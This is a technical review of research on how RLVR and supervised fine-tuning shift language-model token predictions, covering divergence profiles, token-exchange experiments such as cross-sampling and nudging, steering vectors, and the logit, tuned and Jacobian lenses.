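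*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* attributes the sparsity to the gradient. As in SFT, the gradient for a token with probability $p$ is proportional to $1-p$, so it is largest for low-probability tokens. But in RLVR the model trains on text it generates, so most of the tokens it trains on already had high probability. At a position where one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, $1-p$ averages about 0.02 over the tokens the model would generate. At a position with two equally likely tokens, it is 0.5, or 25 times as much. This explains why confident predictions tend to stay as they are, but not why training changes some uncertain predictions and not others.

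Changes also become more concentrated as training continues. The Qwen team took checkpoints from a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and ran the final checkpoint's responses through each one. Divergence from the base model rose steadily, and the 95th and 99th percentiles rose faster than the lower ones. The set of high-divergence positions became more similar to the final checkpoint's set, slowly at first and much faster near the end. Part of that late increase is guaranteed, because the final checkpoint's set is compared with itself.

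If useful learning happens at a few positions, giving them more weight in training might help. The team tried this by multiplying each token's advantage by a factor of up to 1.15 that grew with how much the model's prediction had changed since the last round. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. But the opposite scheme, which cut a token's weight by up to 15% as that change grew, reached 44.9%. Since both helped about equally, the experiment gives no particular reason to favor the positions that change most.

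### The start, middle and end of a response

For both versions of the 32B model, average divergence is highest near the start of the response, falls through the middle, and rises modestly toward the end. The team links the early peak to the choice of an approach, and the late rise to how the model formats its answer and when it stops. Both explanations are plausible, but an unfamiliar prompt format could also add to the early peak, as it can for chat models.

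The average curve resembles Lin and colleagues' curve for chat tuning, but averaging obscures changes scattered through the individual responses. An RLVR-trained model differs from the base model at one or two tokens at a time throughout a response, with long stretches of agreement in between, while Qi and colleagues' safety-trained models differ mainly in the opening tokens.

### Uncertain predictions and the clipping limit

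Low-divergence positions mostly have low entropy. SimpleRL's changes are concentrated at positions where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO's high-divergence positions also include many where the base model was confident.

Much of this difference seems to come from clipping, a limit on how much training can change a token's probability in one round. In the 7B runs, a round consists of 16 responses to each of 512 problems, followed by 16 updates to the weights. Let $r_t$ be the written token's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the round. The token stops contributing to the update once $r_t$ exceeds $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ in a successful response or drops below $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ in a failed one. DAPO keeps $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2 but raises $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ from 0.2 to 0.28, a change known as clip-higher.

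Because the limit applies to a ratio, it restricts unlikely tokens the most. A token with a probability of 0.90 can rise all the way to 1 without reaching either upper limit. A token at 0.01 reaches the lower of them at 0.012 and the higher at 0.0128. If it rose exactly to the limit in every round, it would need about 22 rounds to reach 0.5 with $\epsilon_{\text{high}}=0.2$ and about 16 with 0.28. (Updates for other tokens can carry it past the limit, so these figures are only a guide.)

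To isolate the effect, the Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data with each setting. With the tighter limit, fewer positions changed, but the largest changes were larger and the average divergence at the start of the response was higher. The base model had been uncertain at most high-divergence positions, and the trained model became confident there. With the looser limit, more of the changes overturned a confident prediction, and the trained model kept more of its uncertainty.

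These results are consistent with the limit, because when unlikely tokens can rise only slowly, it is easier for training to raise tokens that are already likely. If the probabilities of two tokens at a position go from 0.50 each to 0.98 and 0.02, the JS divergence is 0.18. This is well above the team's usual threshold of 0.1, even though training has only made the model favor one of two tokens that were already likely.

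### The same word at changed and unchanged positions

The words at high-divergence positions under DAPO include common function words, words used in reasoning and pieces of equations. Low-divergence positions mostly hold numerals, operators and other parts of mathematical expressions. It may be too hasty to conclude from this that RLVR changes how the model connects its steps and leaves the calculations alone, much as Lin and colleagues concluded that chat tuning changes style.

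The word "the" shows why such a list isn't enough. It is among the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, but divergence is low at most of its occurrences. Suppose a response contains "the" 60 times and the prediction changes noticeably at three of them. Over a thousand responses, that would put "the" high on the list, even though 95% of its occurrences show no noticeable change. The divergence depends on which words are likely at that point in the solution. The main alternative to "the" might be "a" in one sentence and, in another, a word that would begin a different line of argument.

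### New top tokens the base model already ranked high

At high-divergence positions, the trained model's top token is usually one that the base model already ranked near the top. More than 80% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions, and more than 90% of SimpleRL's, were among the base model's top three. Around 30% were already ranked first, so training changed the probabilities there but not the top token. Sharpening could explain those cases but not the other 70%, because changing the temperature doesn't change which token ranks first.

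Comparing the $k$ most probable tokens from each model gives the same impression. The share of tokens common to both lists rises sharply between $k=1$ and $k=2$, and from there it averages over 80% for SimpleRL and slightly less for DAPO. In the 7B runs, the looser clipping limit reorders the first few tokens more, while the tighter limit leaves less overlap further down the list. The lower-ranked tokens may hardly matter, because under the tighter limit one or two tokens have most of the probability.

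RLVR rarely promotes a token to which the base model gave a very low probability. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at high-divergence positions had a base probability under 0.01, and for SimpleRL the share was nearly zero. In a long solution with 300 positions above the threshold, 5% would still be 15 tokens. The team notes that these rare cases may be important for the gains in accuracy. The looser clipping limit makes them more common.

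The Qwen team interprets RLVR as steering the model toward solutions that remain accessible to the base model. The evidence for this is good at single positions, but "accessible" has to be a weak claim when applied to a whole response. If a solution depends on 100 tokens that each have a probability of 0.3 under the base model, the base model will write that exact solution about once in $10^{52}$ attempts. Its chance of solving the problem is much higher, because many other correct solutions exist. Still, a whole response can be unlikely even if the base model ranks every token in it highly.

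### Supervised fine-tuning changes more positions

To test whether all fine-tuning is this sparse, the Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-32B by SFT on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On AIME problems, the SFT model had many more high-divergence positions than the DAPO version. Its divergence peaked near the start, as the DAPO version's did, but stayed elevated throughout the response. Its top tokens were more often outside the base model's top three and more often had a very low probability under the base model.

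Two other studies make the same comparison with different measures. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems by SFT and by GRPO, then computed KL divergence and changes in token rank. *The Imitation Game* also used GRPO and counted shifted positions.

| Study | Text for SFT | Measure | After SFT | After RL |
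|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse but Critical* | 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | JS divergence on AIME | Elevated across the response | Near zero at over 83% of positions |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-32B's correct solutions to the RL problems | Average KL, MATH-500 | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| Huan and colleagues | The same | Average KL, IFEval | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| *The Imitation Game* | About 114,000 written solutions | Shifted positions | 5.5% | 0.2% |

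In all three studies, SFT changed predictions more than RL did. The figures from the first and last studies can also be roughly compared. Under SimpleRL, fewer than 2% of positions changed noticeably, and the new top token came from outside the base model's top three at fewer than 10% of the high-divergence positions. Multiplying these figures shows that large changes that would count as shifted make up less than 0.2% of all positions, close to the 0.2% for GRPO in *The Imitation Game*. The same multiplication for DAPO gives an upper limit of 3.4%.

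The training was not well matched, though. In *The Imitation Game*, SFT ran for about 1,500 steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, while GRPO ran for 190 steps on about 10,000 prompts at a fifth of that rate, with a small KL penalty. Those settings alone would make the SFT model move further. The Qwen team's SFT data came from a different source than DAPO's. In a separate check with the same amount of data and number of steps, they found that SFT moved the weights of the 32B model about 2.4 times as far as reinforcement learning did, and those of a 7B model about seven times as far.

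Huan and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, because both of their methods used the same problems. Their results on IFEval, a test of following instructions that has nothing to do with mathematics, are the most informative. After SFT, predictions on IFEval had moved about three quarters as far as on mathematics. After GRPO, they had hardly moved. Scores followed the same pattern:

| Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500 | IFEval |
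|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.4% | 69.2% |
| SFT on solutions with long reasoning | 85.0% | 42.3% |
| SFT on solutions without it | 77.2% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 87.8% | 70.0% |

The larger change from SFT thus brought no advantage in mathematics and considerably worsened performance elsewhere. *The Imitation Game* also found that changing more positions did not lead to greater improvement. SFT raised Qwen3-8B's average on general reasoning tests from 60.2% to 61.7%, and GRPO raised it to 63.8%.

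Both methods used the same problems, but SFT trained on solutions from Qwen3-32B, while GRPO trained on responses from the model being trained. Another model's solutions contain tokens to which the trained model gives low probability. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.001, SFT produces a nearly maximal gradient every time that token appears in the data, but in RLVR the model would sample it only about once in every thousand times it reaches that position. SFT may therefore change more positions because its training text is unlikely under the model, and not because it trains by imitation. Running SFT on the model's own correct answers could distinguish these explanations, but none of these comparisons includes that experiment.

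The Qwen team found that SFT's high-divergence positions had high base entropy more often than DAPO's did, but they point out that the base model may be less certain because the SFT model's writing is unfamiliar to it. The SFT model's own entropy at those positions was much lower.

### "Wait", "perhaps" and the later part of a response

Reasoning models write "wait" before checking a step and "alternatively" before trying another method. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* examines these words by replaying responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B through smaller models and recording where a smaller model's top token differed. Frequent mismatches included "wait", "perhaps", "maybe", "let" and "alternatively".

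The mismatch rate between the reasoning model and either a base model or an instruction-tuned model of 1.5 billion parameters fell to around 20% of positions, then rose again and stayed at about 30%. Mismatches between an instruction-tuned model and its base, by contrast, faded along the response. The reasoning model's mismatch rate was about 40% at the start of each sentence and fell to about 15% within the first several tokens. The instruction-tuned model and its base showed no such pattern within sentences.

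The reasoning model was more than 20 times as large as the models it was compared with, so some of the mismatches could reflect size. But size is unlikely to explain most of them, because throughout the response, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on similar data, agreed with the large one far more often than those models did.

But the result doesn't describe reinforcement learning directly, because both of these reasoning models learned by SFT on text from DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen team also found that divergence stayed elevated throughout the response when they trained a 32B model on such text and compared it with its own base, which removes the difference in size. After RLVR, average divergence fell through the middle of the response. Whether the difference fades therefore seems to depend on how a reasoning model was trained. Models that imitate another model's long reasoning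 keep differing from the base, while models trained by RLVR mostly agree with it except at scattered positions.

Huan and colleagues also found that connecting words such as "But" and "So" were prominent among the tokens shifted by reinforcement learning with GRPO, while SFT shifted many kinds of words, including some with no clear connection to the task. They take this as a sign that GRPO adjusts the logic of a solution. The evidence is weak, since many other kinds of change also shift connecting words. A list of shifted tokens also can't distinguish a "wait" that leads the model to find an error from one that is only a habit. Replacing the token and letting the model continue is a better test.

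### Whether the prefixes matter more than the tokens

These studies describe training by its effect on tokens. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, proposes looking at the states the model is trained on. A state is a prefix, meaning the prompt and everything written so far. SFT trains on prefixes from a fixed dataset, which the model might never produce by itself, while reinforcement learning trains on prefixes from the model's own responses. On this view, RLVR does little damage to other abilities because it adjusts the model only on prefixes it already produces.

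Nie tested the idea with on-policy distillation, which combines features of both. The student model writes a response, a teacher model continues from prefixes of that response, and the student learns to imitate the continuations. The teacher was a copy of Qwen3-0.6B-Base made worse by deliberately heavy SFT.

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
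| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Heavy SFT (the teacher) | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Student of that teacher | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

The student beat its teacher on all three tests. Nie concludes that a student need not inherit a teacher's failures if it learns on its own prefixes. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, a simpler explanation is that the student started as the base model and moved part of the way toward the teacher, since it scored between the two. It beat both models only on GSM8K, where it scored 1.8 points above the base model. That gain could be chance, because a score near 45% has a standard error of about 1.4 points even with all 1,319 test problems.

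Other results in the same study suggest that the target tokens matter a great deal. Mild SFT used prefixes from a dataset, yet it had the best GSM8K score and lost almost nothing on the other tests. When the student still learned on its own prefixes but matched only the teacher's next-token distribution at each one, without a longer continuation to imitate, its GSM8K score fell to 4.0%.

Nie claims only that the source of the prefixes can matter as much as the training signal, which is more moderate than the title. The study used one small model and did not measure divergence by position, so it can't show whether training on a model's own prefixes makes RLVR's changes sparse. Its results do show that a summary measure of drift can miss differences in performance. Nie estimated how far each model's responses had drifted from the base model's, using the words they contained. The heavy SFT model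 and its student had almost identical drift (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the heavy SFT model kept about 83% of the base model's performance on TruthfulQA and MMLU, while the student kept about 95%.

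## Exchanging tokens between the two models

A divergence profile shows where two models' predictions differ, but not whether the difference affects the answer. To find out, researchers let one model write the response while the other supplies the tokens at chosen positions, then check whether accuracy changes. Qi and colleagues did something similar when they gave base models the opening words of a refusal. In other experiments, researchers exchange tokens throughout the response.

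### Cross-sampling in both directions

*Sparse but Critical* calls its version cross-sampling. One model writes, the other intervenes, and both read the same prefix at every step:

1. Compute the JS divergence between the two next-token distributions.
2. If it exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ and fewer than $k$ interventions have taken place, draw the next token from the intervening model.
3. Otherwise, draw it from the writing model.
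4. Add the token to the prefix and repeat until the response ends.

After $k$ interventions, the writing model finishes the response alone, so a plot of accuracy against $k$ shows how many interventions it takes to gain or lose the benefit of training. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024. It counts only the tokens that changed, because the intervening model often draws the same token the writing model would have used.

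| Writing model | Intervening model | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Inserting 38 tokens per response was enough to give the base model SimpleRL's full 17-point gain, and 29 base tokens were enough to remove it. The base tokens also seem to shorten the responses. Dividing the number of exchanged tokens by their share of the response suggests rough lengths of 3,600 tokens when the base model generates with some DAPO tokens inserted, and 1,700 when DAPO generates with some base tokens inserted.

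Accuracy changed gradually in both directions as the budget grew, so the gain doesn't depend on one decisive token. Many of the exchanged tokens would look interchangeable to a human reader.

Changing 13 tokens raised the base model's score on AIME 2025 from 5.3% to over 14%, above SimpleRL's 12.7%. The Qwen team suggests that combining the two models may avoid some of the trained model's failures. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and choosing a point on a noisy curve favors high values, so the gap between 14% and 12.7% could be due to chance.

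### How much follows from the method

Cross-sampling with a large enough budget is bound to make the combination resemble the intervening model, which writes the token wherever the two differ substantially. For a threshold on KL divergence and no limit on the budget, *Sparse but Critical* proves that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,P_{\text{int}})\le\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

where $P_{\text{mix}}$ and $P_{\text{int}}$ are the distributions over whole responses for the combination and the intervening model, and $N_0$ is the number of positions at which the writing model chose the token. This follows from the chain rule. Positions with an intervention add nothing, because there the combination and the intervening model have the same distribution, and every other position adds at most $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.03$ and 1,000 such positions, the limit is a loose 30 nats, but the true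 total should be far smaller because most positions have almost no divergence.

Either model becomes nearly the same as the other when given enough of the other's tokens, so the results in the two directions are not independent confirmations. They do show that the many small differences below the threshold contribute little to accuracy. This did not follow from the proof, since thousands of small differences might have added up.

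### Controls for the position and the token

The Qwen team also replaced base tokens with DAPO's at random positions on AIME 2024, and accuracy rose much more slowly with each replacement. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compares several ways of choosing positions at equal replacement rates. The most efficient was to replace the base tokens that training had made much less likely, as measured by the log-ratio. This reached the trained model's accuracy after replacing about 10% of tokens. Choosing by KL divergence took more replacements, and choosing by the base model's entropy took more still.

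Random positions are a weak control, however. The models agree at most positions, so a random replacement usually inserts the token that the base model would have written. The same effect may explain some of the log-ratio rule's efficiency, because the rule acts only after the base model has drawn a token and can keep a suitable one. In the SimpleRL test, about half of the 75 interventions per response changed nothing. A fairer control would match the number of tokens that change, for example by exchanging different random subsets of the high-divergence positions.

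Zhang and colleagues ran more informative controls on Qwen3-4B-Base, using 16 responses to each of 120 AIME problems. Their main test, the exchange described earlier, replaced tokens wherever the two models' top tokens differed, which was about 4% of tokens.

| Change to the base model's writing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| First word is always "Alright" | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
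| The trained model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| The trained model writes everything | 19.3% |

The exchange recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. The trained model usually starts with "Alright", and this word alone recovered 35% of the gain. The third row controls for position by using the trained model to find the disagreements but keeping the base model's preferred token there instead of sampling one. The remaining 3.7 points therefore come from the trained model's choice of tokens.

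Finding the positions is easier than knowing what to write there. If one picks a position from the 10% with the highest KL divergence and another from the rest, the base model's entropy is higher at the first about 95% of the time. The trained model writes "Wait" 5.7 times per response, but inserting "Wait" whenever the base model started a heading after a formula cut accuracy by more than half.

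One problem, which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation, shows why the context matters. The solutions fall into two families. In one response, the base model had counted 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, for a total of 118, and its most likely next token would have started a new heading. The trained model supplied "Wait" instead, and a check for overlap between the families followed. The base model wrote most of this check, found one pair that it had counted twice, and answered 117, which is correct.

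Another useful control is to insert some other plausible token at the same positions. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a few of the hardest problems, using random candidates from the base model. None of 480 responses was correct, compared with 3 of 480 with the trained model's tokens, a difference too small to support a conclusion. This control matters even more for reverse cross-sampling, because without it one can't tell whether the base model's choices are bad or whether SimpleRL would do as badly after any 29 tokens it would not have chosen.

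### Tokens from a smaller model

In *Nudging*, a large base model generates text until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small, weaker chat model then adds one word, and the base model continues. The two models can have different tokenizers because the method exchanges whole words and never compares the models' distributions.

The method relies on the base model being uncertain at the positions where tuning would have changed its choice. For Llama-2-70B and its chat version on GSM8K, the top tokens differed at more than 90% of the positions where the base model's top probability was below 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 caught over 80% of the shifted positions while selecting only 11% of all positions.

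In most tests, about 10% of the final tokens came from the small model. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning and general knowledge.

| Large base model | Alone | With URIAL prompt | With nudging | Small chat model alone | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 33.8 | 47.6 | 57.9 | 42.5 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12.4 | 59.8 | 70.3 | 55.7 | 74.4 |
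| OLMo-7B | 28.9 | 16.2 | 40.8 | 31.3 | 39.2 |

Nudging did better on average than either of the models it combined. The two models can come from different families. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7% alone and Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 25.5%, but together they scored 65.3%. The small model couldn't solve most of the problems that the pair solved, so it can't have supplied those solutions.

These gains probably overstate the improvement in reasoning, though. For mathematics, the grader takes the last number in the response, so a base model that answers correctly and then writes another question can lose credit. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-2-70B repeats the question after answering. Under nudging, the small model can also end the response. The URIAL prompt alone raised Gemma's average by 47 points, about four fifths of nudging's improvement. Much of the small model's contribution may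 therefore have been to format the answer and end the response.

The paper compares nudging with URIAL and with two other ways of combining models' predictions. None of these comparisons includes a version that places the small model's words at random positions, so they don't show how much the uncertainty rule contributes.

### Changing a single token

A simpler experiment changes one token and has the same model write everything else. Zhou (2026) ran this test with Llama-3.1-8B and two models tuned from it, as part of *Same Targets, Different Computation*, a study mainly about how a model's layers depend on one another. For each GSM8K problem, Zhou found the first disagreement about content, forced either the base model's token or the tuned model's, and let the tuned model finish. The grader saw only the text after the forced token.

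| Tuned model | Problems | With its own token | With the base model's token | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,120 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 3.2 points (0.5 to 5.8) |
| Tulu 3, final version | 1,243 | 80.9% | 78.4% | 2.5 points (0.5 to 4.5) |

Each branch gets one token and the same model writes the rest, so differences in formatting or stopping are less of a concern than in *Nudging*. The effect is small but consistent across the two models. The tuned model could usually still solve the problem after one unwanted token, whereas reverse cross-sampling keeps inserting such tokens.

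Where the two models disagree, the base model's token is by definition not the tuned model's first choice. Forcing the tuned model to use its own second choice might lower scores just as much, in which case the drop would have little to do with the base model. Zhou lists a comparison with alternatives of matched rank among the released results, but the paper gives no scores for it.

### Steering the base model instead of replacing its tokens

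Researchers can also influence the base model at selected positions without supplying any tokens. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences of reasoning models into 5 to 15 categories using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few recurring directions. For each category, they trained a vector that makes that kind of reasoning step more likely when added to the base model's residual stream.

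During generation, the researchers compared the two models' top tokens. Where these differed, they used the reasoning model's internal state to choose a category, and the base model wrote the next token with that category's steering vector added. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this method recovered an average of 76% of the accuracy gap on three sets of mathematics problems while steering about 5 to 12% of tokens. For four models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on another model's reasoning, it recovered only 11%, even though it steered 12 to 24% of tokens.

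Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning its base model already has, while SFT on another model's reasoning also teaches new kinds. They acknowledge that the figure for SFT could instead be low because they failed to find good vectors.

They also ran a more complete set of controls than the token-exchange studies, changing one or two components at a time for two of the models trained by reinforcement learning:

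| Steering | Gap recovered, 1.5B and 32B models |
|---|---|
| Full method | about 77% for both |
| Random category | 20 to 28% |
| Random positions | −8% and 28% |
| Random directions in place of the trained vectors | −28% and −13% |

The gain from steering depends on the position, category and vector. The 32B model still recovered 28% of the gap when steered at random positions, so some of its gain didn't depend on position.

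### From few tokens to a small change

The second model can contribute a lot through a few tokens, so the fact that a few tokens reproduce the benefit of post-training in these experiments doesn't show that post-training changes little. Suppose a model has solved an AIME problem and supplies only the final answer, which is always a whole number from 0 to 999. The answer takes at most a few tokens out of 1,000, but it lets the base model get the problem right without solving it.

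In cross-sampling, the intervening model also processes the whole prefix at every step, and its predictions determine both when to intervene and what to write. The timing alone could carry up to 229 bits, since there are about $10^{69}$ ways to choose 38 positions out of 1,000, while an AIME answer needs only 10 bits. This is a limit on what the exchanges could convey, not an estimate of what they did convey, and nothing in RLVR would train a model to send coded messages. Still, the same arithmetic shows that a small number of interventions isn't enough to rule out that they produce correct answers by manipulating tokens, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions, with so few vectors, hold too little information to do so.

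Some of the exchanged tokens did contain results. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, but 2.2% were numbers, or roughly five per response. In one geometry problem, the base model would have given a length as 0, but the trained model gave 6.

None of these studies included a control that combines the strengths of *Nudging* and cross-sampling. In such a control, a small model trained by RLVR, too weak to solve the problems itself, would supply tokens to a much larger base model. If accuracy still rose, the better explanation would be that the base model only needed direction, since the small model could hardly be providing the solutions.

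Repeated sampling tests more directly what the base model can do alone. Zhang and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts per problem. The trained model was nearly twice as likely to succeed on any one attempt, but the two models solved almost the same share of problems at least once, 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained model. Some of these successes may be luck, since guessing a random number from 0 to 999 on each attempt would solve about 23% of problems within 256 attempts.

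## Comparing the layers of both models with the logit lens and its successors

Exchanging tokens can show which changed predictions matter for the answer, but not how either model arrived at them. Each model builds its prediction over several dozen layers, and the two may agree through most of them. A researcher can check this by replaying the same text through both models and converting the residual stream after every layer into a ranking of tokens.

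### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the model's last two steps, normalization (which rescales a vector to a standard size) and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and applies them to the vector $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell(\cdot\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. At the last layer, it reproduces the model's actual output, so comparing the two is a useful test of the code.

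Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what the method leaves out. If $F_k$ is the output of layer $k$, the final vector of a model with $L$ layers is

$$h_L=h_\ell+\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}F_k(h_{k-1})$$

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that a token ranked first at layer 10 may lose its place later, and that information the model later uses may never appear among the top tokens.

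*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows a clear late reversal. It traces a word's probability through the layers of a 28-layer model when the prompt forbids it. In cases where the model obeyed but would otherwise almost certainly have written the word, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the instruction. Someone who looked only at layer 25 would have expected the model to disobey.

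To compare two models, a researcher runs the same text through both and applies the lens at one position after every layer, which gives a ranking of tokens for each layer of each model. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two 32-layer models. It continues the earlier example of a response that can begin with "Sure", "To" or "I", and its last row repeats the final probabilities from that example.

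| Layer | Base model: Sure, To, I | Post-trained model: Sure, To, I | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.0001 |
| 16 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.27, 0.44, 0.29 | 0.0003 |
| 24 | 0.15, 0.52, 0.33 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 28 | 0.08, 0.57, 0.35 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 32 | 0.05, 0.60, 0.35 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.27 |

In the post-trained model, "Sure" becomes the top token between layers 24 and 28 and stays on top. The two models' distributions start to separate earlier, while "To" is still the top token in both. A divergence threshold of 0.01 would place the split at layer 24, and a threshold of 0.1 would place it at layer 28. The first layer where the models' top tokens differ is layer 8, but the three tokens are practically tied there. It is safer to use the layer after which the final layer's top token stays on top.

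The layer where the readouts separate is not necessarily where the change originates, and finding the origin takes interventions on the layers themselves.

### Why early layers mislead

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the logit of "yes" and the second as the logit of "no". At layer 10 the vector is $(1,0)$, and the layers after it swap the two numbers. Leaving normalization aside, the logit lens at layer 10 gives "yes" a probability of 0.73, but the model's final output gives that probability to "no".

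Real models have the same problem in thousands of dimensions. Only the last layers must match the unembedding, and earlier ones can store a concept in whatever direction is useful for the next computation. Belrose and colleagues measured which components of the residual stream vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B, and found that these patterns differ more between layers that are further apart. Later layers may also add nearly the same vector to every text. The rest of the model can come to depend on that constant, which the logit lens leaves out.

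They also measured the bias this causes by averaging the lens's distributions over a large amount of text, averaging the model's final distributions in the same way, and computing the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, or about 2.8 to 3.5 nats. For comparison, the divergence between the averaged final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, was 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read.

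This bias can make two models look more alike than they are. If the lens ranks the same unrelated tokens highest at layer 5 of both models, the divergence there will be close to zero even if post-training has changed the vector in a direction that later layers turn into "Sure". A divergence that stays flat through the early layers and rises late could therefore mean either that post-training changed only the late layers or that the lens couldn't decode the early ones.

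### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to train a correction for each layer. The tuned lens passes the vector through a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a constant vector $b_\ell$ before the usual two steps:

$$p^{\text{tuned}}_\ell(\cdot\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,p^{\text{tuned}}_\ell)$, where $p_L$ is the model's final distribution, and leaves the model unchanged. It starts from the logit lens, with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, and uses about 65 million tokens. In the two-number example, training would make $A_{10}$ swap the numbers back, so the readout would be "no".

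The improvement is largest in relative terms where the logit lens is weakest. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied both to about 205,000 tokens in a 12-layer model and recorded how often the top token was correct:

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 4th | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 8th | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 11th | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 12th (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

A tuned-lens readout is the best estimate of the model's final prediction that this kind of map can extract from one layer. It therefore forecasts the output well but is a less reliable record of what the layer has computed. For example, a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood has the unstated intermediate step "heart", but the lens is trained only to predict the model's answer. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that, in tests on such prompts, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead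 to the final answer.

In a comparison of two models, this could make a change appear at too early a layer. Suppose that a post-trained model begins most of its replies with "Sure". An early layer can easily represent that a reply is starting, and a lens trained on that model's conversations could learn to turn this into a prediction of "Sure". The two models' readouts would then differ at layers that post-training had hardly changed. Belrose and colleagues did test whether their lens relies on directions that matter to the model. They removed directions from the residual stream and found that those with the most influence on the lens also tended to have a large effect on the model's output.

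### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It replaces training with a measurement. If someone changes the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount, the final-layer vector changes at that position and, through attention, at later positions too. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes how. The lens averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts of general text:

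$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

It then reads a vector by using $J_\ell$ in place of all the layers that follow:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

In the two-number example, $J_{10}$ is the matrix that swaps the numbers, so this lens would also give "no". The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity.

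The top tokens are words that such a vector tends to make the model write, either now or later, because the average includes effects on every later position and covers many unrelated contexts. The scores are therefore not next-token probabilities, although the softmax makes them look that way. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, its response contained only the counting. As it counted, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the response. The readout became the next token only in the last few layers.

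| Lens | What it does to $h_\ell$ before the output layer | Meaning of the top token |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | The prediction if later layers added nothing |
| Tuned lens | Applies a map trained to match the final prediction | The best guess at the final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | Applies the average derivative to the final layer | A word the vector tends to make the model write, now or later |

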